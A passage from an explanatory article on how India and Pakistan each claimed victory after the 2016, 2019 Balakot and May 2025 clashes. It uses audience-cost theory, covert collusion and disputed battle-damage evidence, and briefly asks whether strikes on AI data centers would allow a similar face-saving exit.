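# How both sides claim victory after limited clashes between nuclear powers, and whether strikes on AI data centers would allow the same exit

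## How a government stops fighting without looking beaten

India and Pakistan are a nuclear dyad, meaning two rival states that both have nuclear weapons. In 2019 and again in May 2025 they fought short clashes that stopped well short of full war. Both times, each government told its own public that it had won (a dual victory claim), and the fighting ended while people were still arguing about what the strikes had destroyed.

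One explanation for these endings is that disagreement over the damage made it easier for leaders to stop. A leader who wants to stop fighting needs a face-saving exit, a way to present the decision at home as something other than defeat, and that is easier when nobody can disprove the leader's account. But leaders may instead stop because they fear nuclear war or because a stronger power pressures them, and claim victory only afterwards. If the first explanation is right, it helps predict how a clash that began with a strike on a rival's AI data centers would end.

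### What backing down costs

Political scientists use the term audience cost for the support a leader loses at home by threatening or fighting and then backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance. At every moment each leader can attack, escalate or back down, and the audience cost of backing down rises the longer the public confrontation lasts. In this model, the leader whose audience would punish a retreat more is less likely to back down. The two sides' visible military strength has no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun.

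Fearon argues that a public threat helps a rival judge which leaders are serious, because leaders expect to be punished at home for backing down. The same prospect of punishment makes the threat hard to withdraw, so a leader ten days into a televised confrontation has less room to back down than on the first day.

Scholars disagree about how often leaders are punished at home for backing down from a threat. Many leaders avoid threats that leave them no way back, and voters may care more about the substance of a policy, or about national honor, than about whether a leader keeps their word. Fearon expected democratic leaders to face more punishment, but generals and party elites can punish an autocrat too. Leaders still need an exit even if they never made a threat, because a public that cares about honor wants to hear that its country was not beaten.

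Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs depend on a free press, because without one the public has no reliable way to learn whether a leader's foreign policy succeeded, and it can't punish a failure it doesn't know about. They write about the press in general, but their argument also applies to bomb damage. If even a free press cannot establish what a strike destroyed, voters are in much the same position as people without a free press.

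### Face, regret and apology

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of face. One is vanity, and the other is what other governments expect a country to do when someone pushes it. He thought the second kind was one of the few things worth fighting over, because a country that gives way once may invite the next demand. A leader looking for a way to stop fighting therefore has two audiences, the public at home and rivals abroad, and a story that satisfies the public may not satisfy the rivals.

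Governments choose their words carefully to protect face. In *Apologies*, a chapter of his book *Honor, Symbols, and War*, the game theorist Barry O'Neill collected 121 incidents between 1980 and 1995 in which states apologized, expressed regret, demanded an apology or refused one. Regretting an act means wishing one had not done it, while apologizing also means accepting moral blame, which can make the apologizer lose face and restores the other side's. Many governments express only regret. After a US cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, President Reagan sent a note of "deep regret" but did not apologize. Receiving governments "note" the words or declare the matter closed, and O'Neill found no case in which one explicitly forgave the other side. He concludes that the words are aimed more at the watching world than at the injured party, which would explain why even a plainly coerced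 apology has some value.

A symbolic demand can also prevent a settlement that both sides would accept on substance. In 1914 Mexican soldiers at Tampico detained several American sailors and soon let them go. President Huerta was ready to apologize, but he balked when the United States also demanded a 21-gun salute to its flag. The quarrel led to a battle that killed several hundred people and to the American occupation of Vera Cruz.

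### When rivals keep each other's secrets

If publicity traps leaders, enemies may share an interest in silence. The political scientist Austin Carson found that they sometimes act on it. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fly fighters and man anti-aircraft guns, and they took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to the spring of 1953. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. American intelligence noticed quickly, but according to a review of Carson's book in Lawfare, the US government kept the secret until it declassified a wave of documents half a century later.

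In an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson explained that exposing Moscow's involvement would have stirred up people at home who wanted a wider war. It would also have suggested to Moscow that Washington cared little about keeping the war limited. Silence avoided the domestic pressure and showed Moscow that Washington did care about limiting the war. In *Secret Wars* (2019), a review for the US Naval War College, Shulsky writes that silence gives both leaderships room to maneuver, because neither has to face public demands for outright victory or risk a humiliating settlement.

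*Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020) contains three reviews of Carson's book and his reply. John Schuessler notes that Carson's account gets both the outcome and the process right in 12 of the book's 16 interventions. But he objects that these were wars the great powers could accept losing, and he doubts that the United States and China would show the same restraint over Taiwan. Jessica Weeks points out that a leader who responds in secret can look passive, and will look worse if the secret leaks. Carson concedes that he had not developed this point. He also told E-International Relations that collusion may encourage intervention, because a state that expects its rival to keep quiet may be readier to intervene in the first place.

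Carson limits his theory to sustained covert campaigns inside larger wars and excludes isolated raids. Yet American officials gave a very similar reason for their silence about one such raid, Israel's bombing of a building in Syria's eastern desert on September 6, 2007. The US government held back its intelligence on the target for seven months. When officials briefed reporters, one said that earlier publicity would have put Syria under "great pressure to retaliate", as The Washington Times (2008) reported. President Bush gave the same explanation in public a few days later. He thought the danger had shrunk by then, though some Israeli officials disagreed, according to Hilary Leila Krieger of the *Jerusalem Post*. The officials had a motive to give this reason, because members of Congress were complaining about the secrecy.

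The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) described the target as a covert nuclear reactor, "damaged beyond repair". The damage was hardly in doubt, but Syria disputed what the building had been. President Bashar al-Assad called it "a military site under construction", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. A government can dismiss the loss of an unfinished military building more easily than the loss of a secret reactor. Assad never had to admit to the bigger loss, and Syria did not strike back.

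Israel and Syria used a different exit from the one India and Pakistan used. They said very little in public, whereas rival claims of victory have to be public. Carson's evidence therefore supports the general idea that public knowledge narrows a leader's choices, but it does not show that contradictory public boasting has the same calming effect as silence.

### What a strike destroyed, and what the loss means

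Battle-damage assessment determines what a strike destroyed and how that loss affects the enemy. *Balakot and the problem of Battle Damage Assessment*, a 2019 commentary by Shaunak Agarkhedkar, quotes the US Defense Department's division of the job into physical, functional and target-system assessment. Roughly, analysts ask what is broken, then whether the target can still function, and then how the loss affects the larger system the target belongs to, such as an air-defense network.

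Outsiders can often see site damage, which is physical harm to buildings and equipment, but they often cannot see capability damage, which is what that harm does to the owner's ability to act. If a missile flattens a workshop, anyone with a satellite photograph can confirm the site damage. Only insiders would know whether the owner had moved the machine tools out a week earlier and how soon production will start again.

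Even site damage can be hard to judge from above. After the Second World War, American survey teams checked estimates made from aerial photographs against what they found on the ground. The estimates were often poor, especially for bombs that exploded well below the roof. Precision weapons made this worse, because a bomb built to penetrate concrete leaves a small hole and does most of its damage inside. Agarkhedkar gives the example of a hangar at Syria's T-4 air base, which Israel struck in April 2018. The hangar seemed from outside to have lost a few panels, but photographs from inside showed almost complete destruction.

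Agarkhedkar was defending the Indian government's account of a disputed air strike, but the argument supports that account less than the commentary suggests. A small hole in a roof is consistent with a wrecked interior, but also with an empty room or a bomb that failed to explode. The hangar shows that a photograph taken from above can fit many different accounts of a strike.

### Four kinds of doubt and a simple condition

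A clash can leave the public unsure about four things:

- how much the strikes damaged, as with the hangar at T-4
- who did it, as with the pilots over Korea
- whether the attacker intended it, as when a missile or a patrol crosses a border and its owner calls this a mistake
- what the damage changed, as with the Syrian building that may or may not have been a reactor

Doubt about who attacked lets the defender put off retaliation, but it does not help an attacker who wants credit at home. Doubt about whether the attack was deliberate helps a government that would rather the incident had never happened. When both sides claim victory, the attacker openly boasts of a deliberate strike, so the two claims have to rest mostly on doubt about how much the strike destroyed and what that changed.

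A simple condition makes this more exact. It is this reference's own simplification and not a result from the literature. Suppose one number can measure damage, and that on the available evidence the public can still believe any figure from L (low) to H (high). The attacker's leader needs to claim at least A to call the strike a success. The defender's leader can shrug off at most D. Both can then claim success if

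H ≥ A and L ≤ D.

The attacker needs some believable figure that is high enough, and the defender needs some believable figure that is low enough. They need not be the same figure. Now suppose inspectors verify the damage at X. The range shrinks to a single point, and both leaders can claim success only if

A ≤ X ≤ D.

In an invented case, one state bombs a depot that holds 100 missiles. Photographs prove that at least 10 are gone, and no more than 60 stood in the part of the depot that the bombs reached, so L is 10 and H is 60. The attacker's leader has promised a heavy blow and needs to claim 30 missiles destroyed. The defender's leader can explain away the loss of 20. While the true number is in doubt, both leaders are safe, because the attacker can announce 50, the defender can admit to 12, and no one can refute either. The table shows what happens if inspectors then publish a verified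 count, and adds a politically stronger defender who can explain away 40.

| Verified losses (X) | Attacker, who needs 30 | Defender who can shrug off 20 | Defender who can shrug off 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 25 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| 35 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 45 | succeeds | fails | fails |

A verified count makes it harder for both leaders to claim victory, but not always impossible. Against the weaker defender, no verified count works for both, because the attacker needs at least A, the defender needs no more than D, and A is larger than D. Both can claim victory only while the count is in doubt. A verified count of 25 would embarrass both leaders and give both a reason to go on fighting. Against the stronger defender, any verified count from 30 to 40 leaves both claims standing.

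The condition covers only whether leaders could stop without looking beaten, and they may not want to stop. A single number for damage is often not enough, because 20 dead civilians may matter more to a public than 20 lost missiles. The two publics may also watch different news and believe different ranges, in which case H should come from the attacker's public and L from the defender's. When both sides strike, each strike has its own set of numbers. A and D can also change over time. If Fearon is right that retreat hurts leaders more the longer a confrontation lasts, A will tend to rise and D to fall, and a range of doubt that was wide enough in the first days may be too narrow a week later. The timing of proof matters for the same reason. American officials published their evidence on the Syrian building after seven months, when much of the pressure to respond had gone.

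### Why the question now arises for AI data centers

In 2026, strikes hit cloud data centers in the Gulf during a war. Some strategists propose that states deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage or strike AI projects, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The obvious target would be a training cluster, the linked chips in one or more data centers on which an AI model is trained. After a kinetic strike, meaning an attack with missiles, bombs or drones, satellite photos could show the burnt hall but not whether the owner had kept a copy of the model elsewhere or how many months of work were lost.

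Under the condition above, that much doubt should help both leaders stop fighting. But an attacker that strikes because it fears a rival's AI needs to slow the rival's program as well as claim victory at home. If it cannot tell whether the program has slowed, the same doubt is a reason to strike again.

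## India and Pakistan in 2016 and 2019: the cross-border raids and Balakot

India and Pakistan each hold part of Kashmir and claim all of it. The clashes of 2016 and 2019 both began when militants attacked Indian forces in the Indian-held part. India holds Pakistan's army responsible for such attacks because many of the groups behind them operate from Pakistan, but it did not use force against Pakistan after militants attacked the Indian parliament in 2001 or Mumbai in 2008. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, and his national security adviser, Ajit Doval, thought India could deter the next attack by hitting back, even though Pakistan had nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) noted that some have called this "offensive defence".

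### September 2016: a raid that Pakistan denied

On September 18, 2016, gunmen attacked an Indian army base at Uri, in Indian-held Kashmir, and killed 18 soldiers, The Express Tribune reported in *'Surgical' farce blows up in India's face*. Eleven days later Lieutenant General Ranbir Singh, the Indian army's head of military operations, announced that his troops had carried out "surgical strikes" on "launch pads" along the Line of Control, where he said militants were waiting to cross. He claimed "significant casualties" but gave no figure. He said in the Indian Army's statement (2016) that the operations "have since ceased", adding, "We do not have any plans for further continuation." He had already told his Pakistani counterpart about the strikes.

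Pakistan's army denied that any raid had happened, so it did not need to retaliate for one. Its press office said that Indian troops had only fired across the line, killing two Pakistani soldiers, and that Pakistani troops had fired back. It called the surgical strike an "illusion" created for effect, Dunya News reported in *Pak Army rejects India's claim of 'surgical strikes across LoC'*.

The two governments disagreed much more about what kind of event this had been than about how many people had died. They could do so because soldiers on the Line of Control regularly shoot at each other. According to an essay on the later crisis for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, there were 5,133 reported ceasefire violations in 2020 alone, with 59 deaths on the Indian side, and they set off no major crisis. Two more deaths could therefore pass as the result of routine firing. But Pakistan's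 army also promised to respond strongly if India ever did carry out a surgical strike on Pakistani soil. If India next crossed the border in a way Pakistan could not deny, the generals would have to act or break that promise.

### February 2019: the bombing, the strike and the reply

On February 14, 2019, a suicide bomber drove into a convoy of Indian paramilitary police near Pulwama, in Indian-held Kashmir, and killed 40 of them. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. India was about two months from a general election.

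Before dawn on February 26, Indian jets bombed a wooded hilltop near the village of Jaba, about 10 kilometers south of Balakot. A madrasa, or religious school, that India described as the group's biggest training camp stood there. The site is in Pakistan proper, outside Kashmir, and India had not bombed Pakistani soil since the 1971 war.

This time Pakistan's military broke the news itself. Its spokesman, Major General Asif Ghafoor, tweeted that the jets had dropped their bombs in the open while fleeing: "No infrastructure got hit, no casualties." India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, said in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Statement by Foreign Secretary on 26 February 2019* (2019) that the strike had "eliminated" a "very large number" of militants, trainers and commanders. He called it a "non-military preemptive action" and said that India had picked a target far from civilians. By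 calling the strike "non-military", India was telling Pakistan's generals that it had not attacked their forces.

Pakistan's response that day fits poorly with the idea that doubt about damage calms a crisis. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pakistan strongly protests Indian aggression, violation of its airspace* (2019), Pakistan's acting foreign secretary told India's envoy that the bombs had landed in an "uninhabited remote area", and at the same meeting promised a "befitting response" at a time and place of Pakistan's choosing. Pakistan had denied the whole event in 2016, but in 2019 it denied only the damage. Indian bombs on its own soil were enough to require a reply, especially after the army's public promise, though the lack of damage may still have affected how large the reply was.

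Pakistani jets retaliated the next morning with six strikes on four targets across the Line of Control while staying, Pakistan said, in their own airspace. The foreign ministry's statement, which DefenceTalk reprinted as *Pakistan Strikes Back at India* (2019), closely resembles Gokhale's. It described a strike on a "non-military target", in daylight and after a clear warning, whose only purpose was to show that Pakistan could defend itself. "We have no intention of escalation," the ministry wrote, but it added that Pakistan was ready to escalate if forced. Prime Minister Imran Khan told the nation that his forces had planned for "no collateral damage, no casualties", according to Small Wars Journal. The military spokesman said that the air force could have hit a major Indian installation in the area but had chosen open ground.

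India rejected this version and said Pakistan had aimed at military facilities and failed. But India also signalled restraint. At a meeting in Beijing that day, its foreign minister, Sushma Swaraj, repeated that the Balakot strike "wasn't a military operation" and said India "doesn't wish to see further escalation" (International Crisis Group, 2019). Khan asked in a television interview whether two countries with such weapons could "afford miscalculation".

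By midday on February 27, each government had hit the other's territory, declared success and announced that it wanted to go no further. Disputed damage and careful wording were not enough to end the clash, because Pakistan had also shot down an Indian fighter jet and captured its pilot.

### The captured pilot and the missile threats

Indian fighters went up to meet the Pakistani jets, and Pakistan shot down one of them, an old Soviet-designed MiG-21. Its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman, ejected and came down in Pakistani-held Kashmir, where Pakistani troops captured him. Within hours, video clips of him, bloodied and answering his interrogators, had spread on social media. This loss was beyond dispute, and India's foreign ministry acknowledged it the same day and demanded Varthaman's "immediate and safe return".

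The best account of the next 24 hours is a Reuters reconstruction, published in Dawn as *How Pakistan, India pulled back from brink of war* (2019). That evening, according to an Indian government source and a Western diplomat, Doval spoke over a secure line to Asim Munir, then head of Pakistan's main intelligence agency. He said the pilot's capture would not make India back off and that India was prepared to escalate. A Pakistani minister and a second Western diplomat separately confirmed an Indian threat to fire six missiles at targets inside Pakistan, though neither would say who had delivered it. The minister said Pakistan had promised to fire three missiles for every Indian one. Nothing suggested that either side was threatening to use nuclear warheads.

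Accounts of India's missile threat conflict. An Indian official told Reuters that India was not aware of any such threat, and Doval's office did not comment. But Khan told parliament on February 28 that there had been a threat of a missile attack the night before, which "got defused". At an election rally in April, Modi said he had been ready for a "night of murder" if Pakistan had kept the pilot. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Night of Murder*, notes that accounts put the number of missiles at six, nine or twelve, and that the threat may have been a bluff. India almost certainly conveyed a threat of some kind, since Khan was talking about it in public within a day. It is unclear whether Modi would have carried it out, and a campaign speech is weak evidence that he would have.

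That night John Bolton, the US national security adviser, talked to Doval into the early hours, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called both sides. The Americans wanted the pilot released quickly and an assurance from India that it would not fire. On the morning of February 28, President Trump told reporters in Hanoi that he expected the fighting to end soon. That afternoon Khan announced that Pakistan would release the pilot, and Varthaman went home on March 1. A few days later Pakistan's foreign minister said that American "private diplomacy" had helped, and he also credited China and the United Arab Emirates.

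Disputed damage seems to have done little to ease the crisis in those 24 hours. The most dangerous point came after the best-documented loss, and it passed when outsiders pressed both sides and Pakistan released the captured Indian pilot. As with a disputed strike, both leaders could describe the release as they liked. Khan called it a gesture of peace, while Modi could present it as a surrender to his threat.

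Doubt about Balakot probably mattered more to the peace that followed. Modi had lost a jet and seen a pilot paraded on video. If Indian voters had also believed that the original strike hit only trees, he would have found it much harder to stop there. On March 9 both foreign ministries summed up the affair. India's ministry said in its *Statement by the Spokesperson on India Pakistan Situation* (2019), published by the Embassy of India, Cairo, that the Balakot strike had "achieved the intended objective". Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its own *Statement by the Spokesperson* (2019), accused India of lying to its public "for domestic political gains" and boasted of shooting down two Indian aircraft.

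### What India said it had destroyed

Gokhale gave no number of dead at Balakot, and the Indian government never published one. The Week (2019) reported the air force's first estimate within hours of the strike. Sevea (2019), in *India-Pakistan Standoff*, traced later estimates to unnamed officials in the Indian press and to a rally by Amit Shah, the president of Modi's party. Agarkhedkar, who defended the Indian account, relied on a much lower figure from the journalist Francesca Marino.

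| Source of the claim | Casualties at the camp |
|---|---|
| Gokhale, February 26 | "a very large number" |
| Indian Air Force, first estimate | up to 200 |
| Unnamed Indian officials | more than 300 |
| Amit Shah, early March | over 250 |
| Marino's sources | 40 to 50 |
| Pakistan's military | none |

The head of the Indian air force, B. S. Dhanoa, said that his service counts targets, not casualties. That was a reasonable position for an air force, and it left politicians free to give their own casualty figures.

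### What the satellite images show

The first outside checks took about three days. In an analysis republished by The Wire, Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, examined a Planet Labs satellite image taken the morning after the strike. He looked for places where healthy vegetation had disappeared and found three clear impact areas between 150 and 200 meters from the edge of the facility, which matched local journalists' photographs of craters. He saw no damage to the buildings.

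*Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* describes how a second team, at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, located the strike by matching clusters of trees and buildings in videos and photographs taken on the ground to satellite images. The team then compared satellite images from February 25 and 27 and found changes only in the woods. It put the craters about 100 meters from the nearest structures. This differs from the first team's distance, but the two teams measured from different points. Either distance would be a very large miss for the weapon that India reportedly used.

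That weapon was the SPICE 2000, an Israeli kit that turns an ordinary 2,000-pound bomb into a guided one. Bomb fins in the photographs that Ghafoor himself posted closely resemble it. Its circular error probable, the radius within which half the bombs should land, is about three meters. If the misses scatter in the usual bell-curve way, the chance that a bomb lands more than r meters from its aim point is

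2^(−(r/3)²).

The chance of a bomb missing by 10 meters or more is roughly 1 in 2,200. For 100 meters it is effectively zero, yet at least three bombs missed by that much. Bad luck can't explain this, so either the bombs were flying to the wrong coordinates or their guidance failed in the same way each time.

Reuters then obtained a sharper Planet Labs image, taken on March 4, which shows details as small as 72 centimeters, according to The Japan Times's *Satellite images show madrassa buildings still standing* (2019). At least six buildings were standing, and the site looked virtually the same as in April 2018. Lewis, who has long experience reading such images, examined this one and three others from the same day. He told Reuters he would expect to see damage to the buildings from bombs of that size: "I just don't see that here." His remarks appear in The National's fuller version of the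 report, *Satellite images show madrasa buildings still standing at scene of Indian bombing* (2019).

### The argument about holes in the roof

India's defenders say it used a penetrating version of the bomb with less explosive, which would kill everyone inside the camp's buildings but leave the walls standing. Agarkhedkar reports that the air force gave the government twelve radar images of the site, which the air force said showed entry holes in the roofs. The government showed some of the images to journalists but did not release them.

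The satellite pictures cannot refute every part of this, because a 2,000-pound bomb is less than half a meter across and a clean entry hole could be too small to see in the March 4 image. But in The Strategist's *India's strike on Balakot*, Ruser and his colleagues at ASPI argue that the explosion, even from a bomb with a reduced charge, would have done damage visible in a still sharper picture from the day after the strike. According to The Citizen's *Jane's Defence Weekly Says Targets Not Hit by Indian Military*, the defense publication Jane's concluded that even the SPICE 250, a much smaller bomb that some Indian media had suggested, would probably have caused significant damage because the buildings were not hardened against attack. Even the Syrian hangar that Agarkhedkar offers as a comparison had visibly lost some panels, whereas the roofs at Balakot showed no visible damage.

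Pakistan may have repaired any damage before the satellite images were taken. It would have had six days to do so before the March 4 image, but only about a day before the one from February 27. A commentary in ThePrint says Pakistani soldiers covered up the evidence within six hours. They would have had to work on a hilltop, with journalists already on the slopes below, and leave no trace. Repairs also wouldn't explain the craters in the woods.

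The bombs very probably missed. Why they missed is less certain, and three explanations have been in circulation:

- Pakistan said that its jets had chased the Indians off, so that they dumped their bombs.
- Ruser first thought that India might have missed on purpose, to satisfy voters without killing enough people to start a war. He pointed out that Indian sources had leaked the name of a very accurate bomb, which told the Indian public that it could not have missed and might have told Pakistan's generals that the miss was deliberate.
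- In the later article, he and his colleagues suggested a mistake with heights.

A satellite-guided bomb needs a target's height as well as its map position, and height is commonly measured either from sea level or from a smooth mathematical model of the Earth. Around Balakot the two figures differ by about 33 meters. If someone had entered the wrong one, the bomb would have flown accurately to a point 33 meters above the roof and kept going. Coming down at 30 degrees, it would have landed about 57 meters too far on flat ground, and farther on a hilltop, where the ground falls away. The ASPI team found that all three bombs had missed in virtually the same direction and by similar distances. It also found that the paths it reconstructed from the impact points ran parallel and pointed back toward the place where India said it had released the bombs.

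They admit that this may not be the explanation. The pattern makes it less likely that the bombs were dumped in a panic, because they probably wouldn't have fallen so neatly. It is weaker evidence of whether the miss was a mistake or planned, because a pilot told to miss would also shift every aim point the same way. If India missed on purpose, it designed the ambiguity that later let both sides claim success. But if somebody typed in the wrong height, a strike meant to kill hundreds of people failed by accident, and the crisis stayed limited partly through luck.

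### Forty-three days at the bottom of the hill

Pakistan could have settled much of this dispute quickly by opening the site to outsiders. On the day of the strike, Ghafoor invited ambassadors, UN observers and even Indians to see it, then said the weather did not permit a visit. Reuters reporters reached the area within hours. In two visits that week they found four craters, some splintered pine trees and villagers who had heard huge explosions but knew of no deaths. Pakistani guards turned the Reuters team back from the madrasa three times in nine days, according to The Wire's *Reuters team prevented from climbing hill to madrasa site in Balakot*, and the army twice called off official visits. A soldier posted there told the reporters, "They say they killed 300 people but they didn't even get 300 trees." The reporters got within 100 meters of the madrasa and could see it only from below.

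Pakistan let foreign journalists and diplomats into the madrasa only on April 10, six weeks after the strike. Reuters' *Inside the Pakistani madrasa where India said it killed hundreds of terrorists* (2019) describes a place "still not ready to give up its secrets". The Free Press Journal's *Pakistan takes media on tour of Balakot seminary* (2019) reports that officials told the visitors not to "speak too long" to local people. Agarkhedkar adds that tarpaulins still covered parts of the site, and he argues that the delay shows Pakistan had something to hide.

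Pakistan may well have had something to hide at the site, though not necessarily bodies. It denied that there was any militant camp in the area. Yet a signboard on the road to the madrasa had named Masood Azhar, the founder of Jaish-e-Mohammed, as its patron. Residents told Reuters that the group had run the school, though some said it had closed the previous summer. If Pakistan had wanted only to humiliate Modi, it would have let visitors in on the first morning. But an early tour would have shown the world not only undamaged buildings but also an institution that Pakistan preferred not to discuss. That is a guess about motive, but the effect is clearer. By keeping people out, Pakistan kept India's claim alive in India during the weeks when Modi most needed it.

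### The F-16 and the helicopter

India also said that Varthaman had shot down a Pakistani F-16, a much more modern American-made jet, just before he was hit. Pakistan denied this, and at first denied that its F-16s had taken part at all. But on February 28 Indian officers displayed a piece of an American AMRAAM missile, which only the F-16 can carry in Pakistan's fleet. *The War Zone*'s article *We Cut Through The Conflicting Claims And Misinformation Surrounding India's Strikes* (2019) accepted this as proof that F-16s had been "at least, involved". The missile fragment is not evidence that an F-16 was shot down.

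No wreck of the F-16 that India claimed to have shot down ever appeared. Williams (2019), in *Beyond Posturing and Rhetoric*, searched open sources and found no photograph, video or satellite image of one, though many people in the area were filming. He found what looked like a plume of smoke rising from the MiG-21's crash site about half an hour after the fight, and suggests that witnesses on the Indian side of the line saw an Indian jet come down and mistook it for a Pakistani one. In April 2019 the magazine *Foreign Policy* reported that American officials had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing. Its sources were unnamed, and Washington has reasons to protect the reputation of a jet that American companies sell, but a count is still better evidence than anything India produced. The Indian Air Force stood by its claim that it had shot down an F-16.

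Pakistan claimed to have shot down two Indian jets, but nobody has found a trace of the second. *Delivering the message*, an April 2019 commentary in The Strategist, found no independent support for either side's extra kill. The only confirmed loss was one Indian jet, but the Indian public heard that each side had lost one, and the Pakistani public heard that India had lost two and Pakistan none.

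In a Scroll interview six years later, *India's options are limited but military strikes are symbolic, won't deter terror*, Christine Fair, a political scientist at Georgetown University who studies Pakistan's army, calls India's claim to have shot down a Pakistani F-16 a "complete fabrication" and says it "allowed India to back down". The order of events makes this hard to accept as it stands. India announced the kill on February 27, and the reported missile threat came that same evening, so the claim did not stop Indian officials from threatening to escalate. It may have made the ending easier to justify to the public once the pilot was home.

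Fair also argues that satellite analysis comes too late to matter, because the media have moved on by the time the truth is out. The first analyses of Balakot appeared around March 1, the day the pilot returned and only hours after the worst of the crisis. Indian voters still had six weeks of campaigning in which to read them. Her other point, that neither country's media were interested in the findings, is stronger. Indian channels preferred the air force's radar images, and Pakistan's military censored its press. Each public continued to believe a different range of damage estimates, and Modi's approval rating rose.

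The Indian government did hide the cause of a helicopter loss from its own people. On the morning of the air battle an Indian Mi-17 crashed at Budgam, in Indian-held Kashmir, killing six air force personnel on board and a civilian on the ground. Early accounts treated it as an accident. Williams described it as a routine flight with no connection to the fighting, and in March *The War Zone* found nothing to confirm rumors of friendly fire. In October 2019 the new head of the air force, R. K. S. Bhadauria, admitted that an Indian missile had hit the helicopter and called it a "big mistake".

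Those seven people are the only confirmed deaths from two days of air raids and air combat between the countries. If Indians had learned in February that their own side had killed them, the government's account of an alert and effective defense would have looked very different. They learned seven months later, after the government had won the election and the crisis had ended, and the admission caused little trouble.

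### Opposite lessons

In 2020 Bhadauria told a seminar that Balakot was a "clear demonstration" that India could use its air force against militants "and yet have escalation control". Many people had feared that sending in aircraft would lead directly toward nuclear war, and in his view the crisis had proved them wrong. Joshi (2024) makes the stronger claim in *Five Years of Balakot* that the strike called Pakistan's nuclear red lines into question and freed India from deterring itself.

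Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who for years ran the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, drew the opposite conclusion from the same two days. Speaking in London in February 2020, he said the weapons had "deterred India from expanding operations beyond a single unsuccessful airstrike". He also described Pakistan's policy toward a limited Indian attack as "Quid Pro Quo Plus", meaning Pakistan would hit back somewhat harder than it had been hit.

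The two men's arguments rest on incompatible accounts of the strike. Bhadauria's requires that it succeeded and went unpunished, while Kidwai's requires that it failed and that India was too frightened to try again. Because nobody established in public what had happened, each man could go on believing his own account. Proof of a miss would have forced India's air force to ask what the strike had shown about its ability to control anything. A published account of the missile threats might have weakened Pakistan's confidence that its nuclear weapons had kept India to one raid.

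The Stimson Center essay argues that the best possible ending is for both sides to claim victory, and that fears of a rapid slide into nuclear war are overblown because both governments worked hard to signal restraint. But it also notes that both armies concluded that they can strike each other's territory and keep control, with India relying on its larger conventional forces and Pakistan on its nuclear arsenal. Joshua White, a former White House official, was less comfortable. He told Reuters that with basic facts and intentions still "shrouded in mystery", neither country could count on controlling a crisis once it began. In May 2025, after another attack in Kashmir, the two countries escalated "again to unprecedented levels", according to *Operation Sindoor and the Evolution of India's Military Strategy Against Pakistan* (Tarapore, 2025).

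## India and Pakistan in May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 tourists in a meadow at Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir. Many witnesses said the killers had singled out Hindu men. India blamed a group called the Resistance Front and accused Pakistan of backing it. India released little evidence of the link, but most foreign governments believed it because Pakistan had long supported such groups. Pakistan called the evidence fabricated and offered a joint or international investigation. A May 2026 essay in South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center, points out that India was unlikely to accept, so the offer made Pakistan look open at little risk.

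Modi had ordered attacks after Uri and Pulwama, so most observers expected another and argued mainly about its form and size. On April 23 India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's rivers between the two countries. Pakistan warned that it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war. India struck two weeks after suspending the treaty.

Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, reconstructed the next four days in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). He published it on May 28, less than three weeks after the ceasefire, and expected later evidence to correct it. By his count, the conflict was only the second time one nuclear power had used air power on another's territory, after Balakot. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died on both sides combined. He found that Pakistan had made many claims it could not support. India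 had been more careful, but it refused to answer questions about its own losses.

### May 7: nine targets

Shortly after midnight on May 7, India struck nine sites in what it called Operation Sindoor. Five were in Pakistani-held Kashmir and four in Pakistan's Punjab province. Seven were close to Indian-held Kashmir, and the Indian army appears to have hit those with guided artillery and drones.

The other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, drew more attention. Both are in the heartland of Punjab, where India had not struck since the 1971 war, and both had decades-old links to militant groups that attack India. Many people had assumed India would consider them too sensitive to attack. Indian news outlets reported that India used French-made cruise missiles and glide bombs, and debris that Pakistanis reportedly recovered suggests it also used the BrahMos, a cruise missile it makes with Russia. India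 had never fired cruise missiles at Pakistan before.

India's wording closely followed its 2019 statements. India said it had hit only "terrorist infrastructure" and called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory in nature". The strikes did not target Pakistan's armed forces.

India said the strikes had killed over 100 terrorists and acknowledged no civilian deaths. Pakistan said they had killed 40 civilians, including seven women and 15 children. Clary doubts the Indian figure because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and, according to press reports, used it to move people out of the likely targets. Religious schools in Pakistani-held Kashmir had begun closing by May 1. His reasoning does not confirm Pakistan's figure.

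After Balakot, Pakistan said that the bombs had landed among trees, and an argument about Indian competence dominated the following weeks. This time Pakistan accused India of killing civilians, and so conceded that the weapons had reached their targets. The argument about Indian competence was now mostly about the aircraft rather than the strikes themselves.

### The jets that India lost

Within hours Pakistan announced its own success. Its chief military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, said Pakistan had shot down five Indian jets. The Express Tribune's *UK magazine listing points to loss of four Indian Rafales* (2026) lists them as three Rafales, a MiG-29 and a Su-30. The Rafale is a French-made fighter that India began receiving only in 2020. By mid-May Pakistan was claiming to have shot down six jets, five over Indian-held Kashmir and one over Indian Punjab.

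India neither confirmed nor denied this. On May 11 its air force said only that losses are part of combat and that all its pilots were home.

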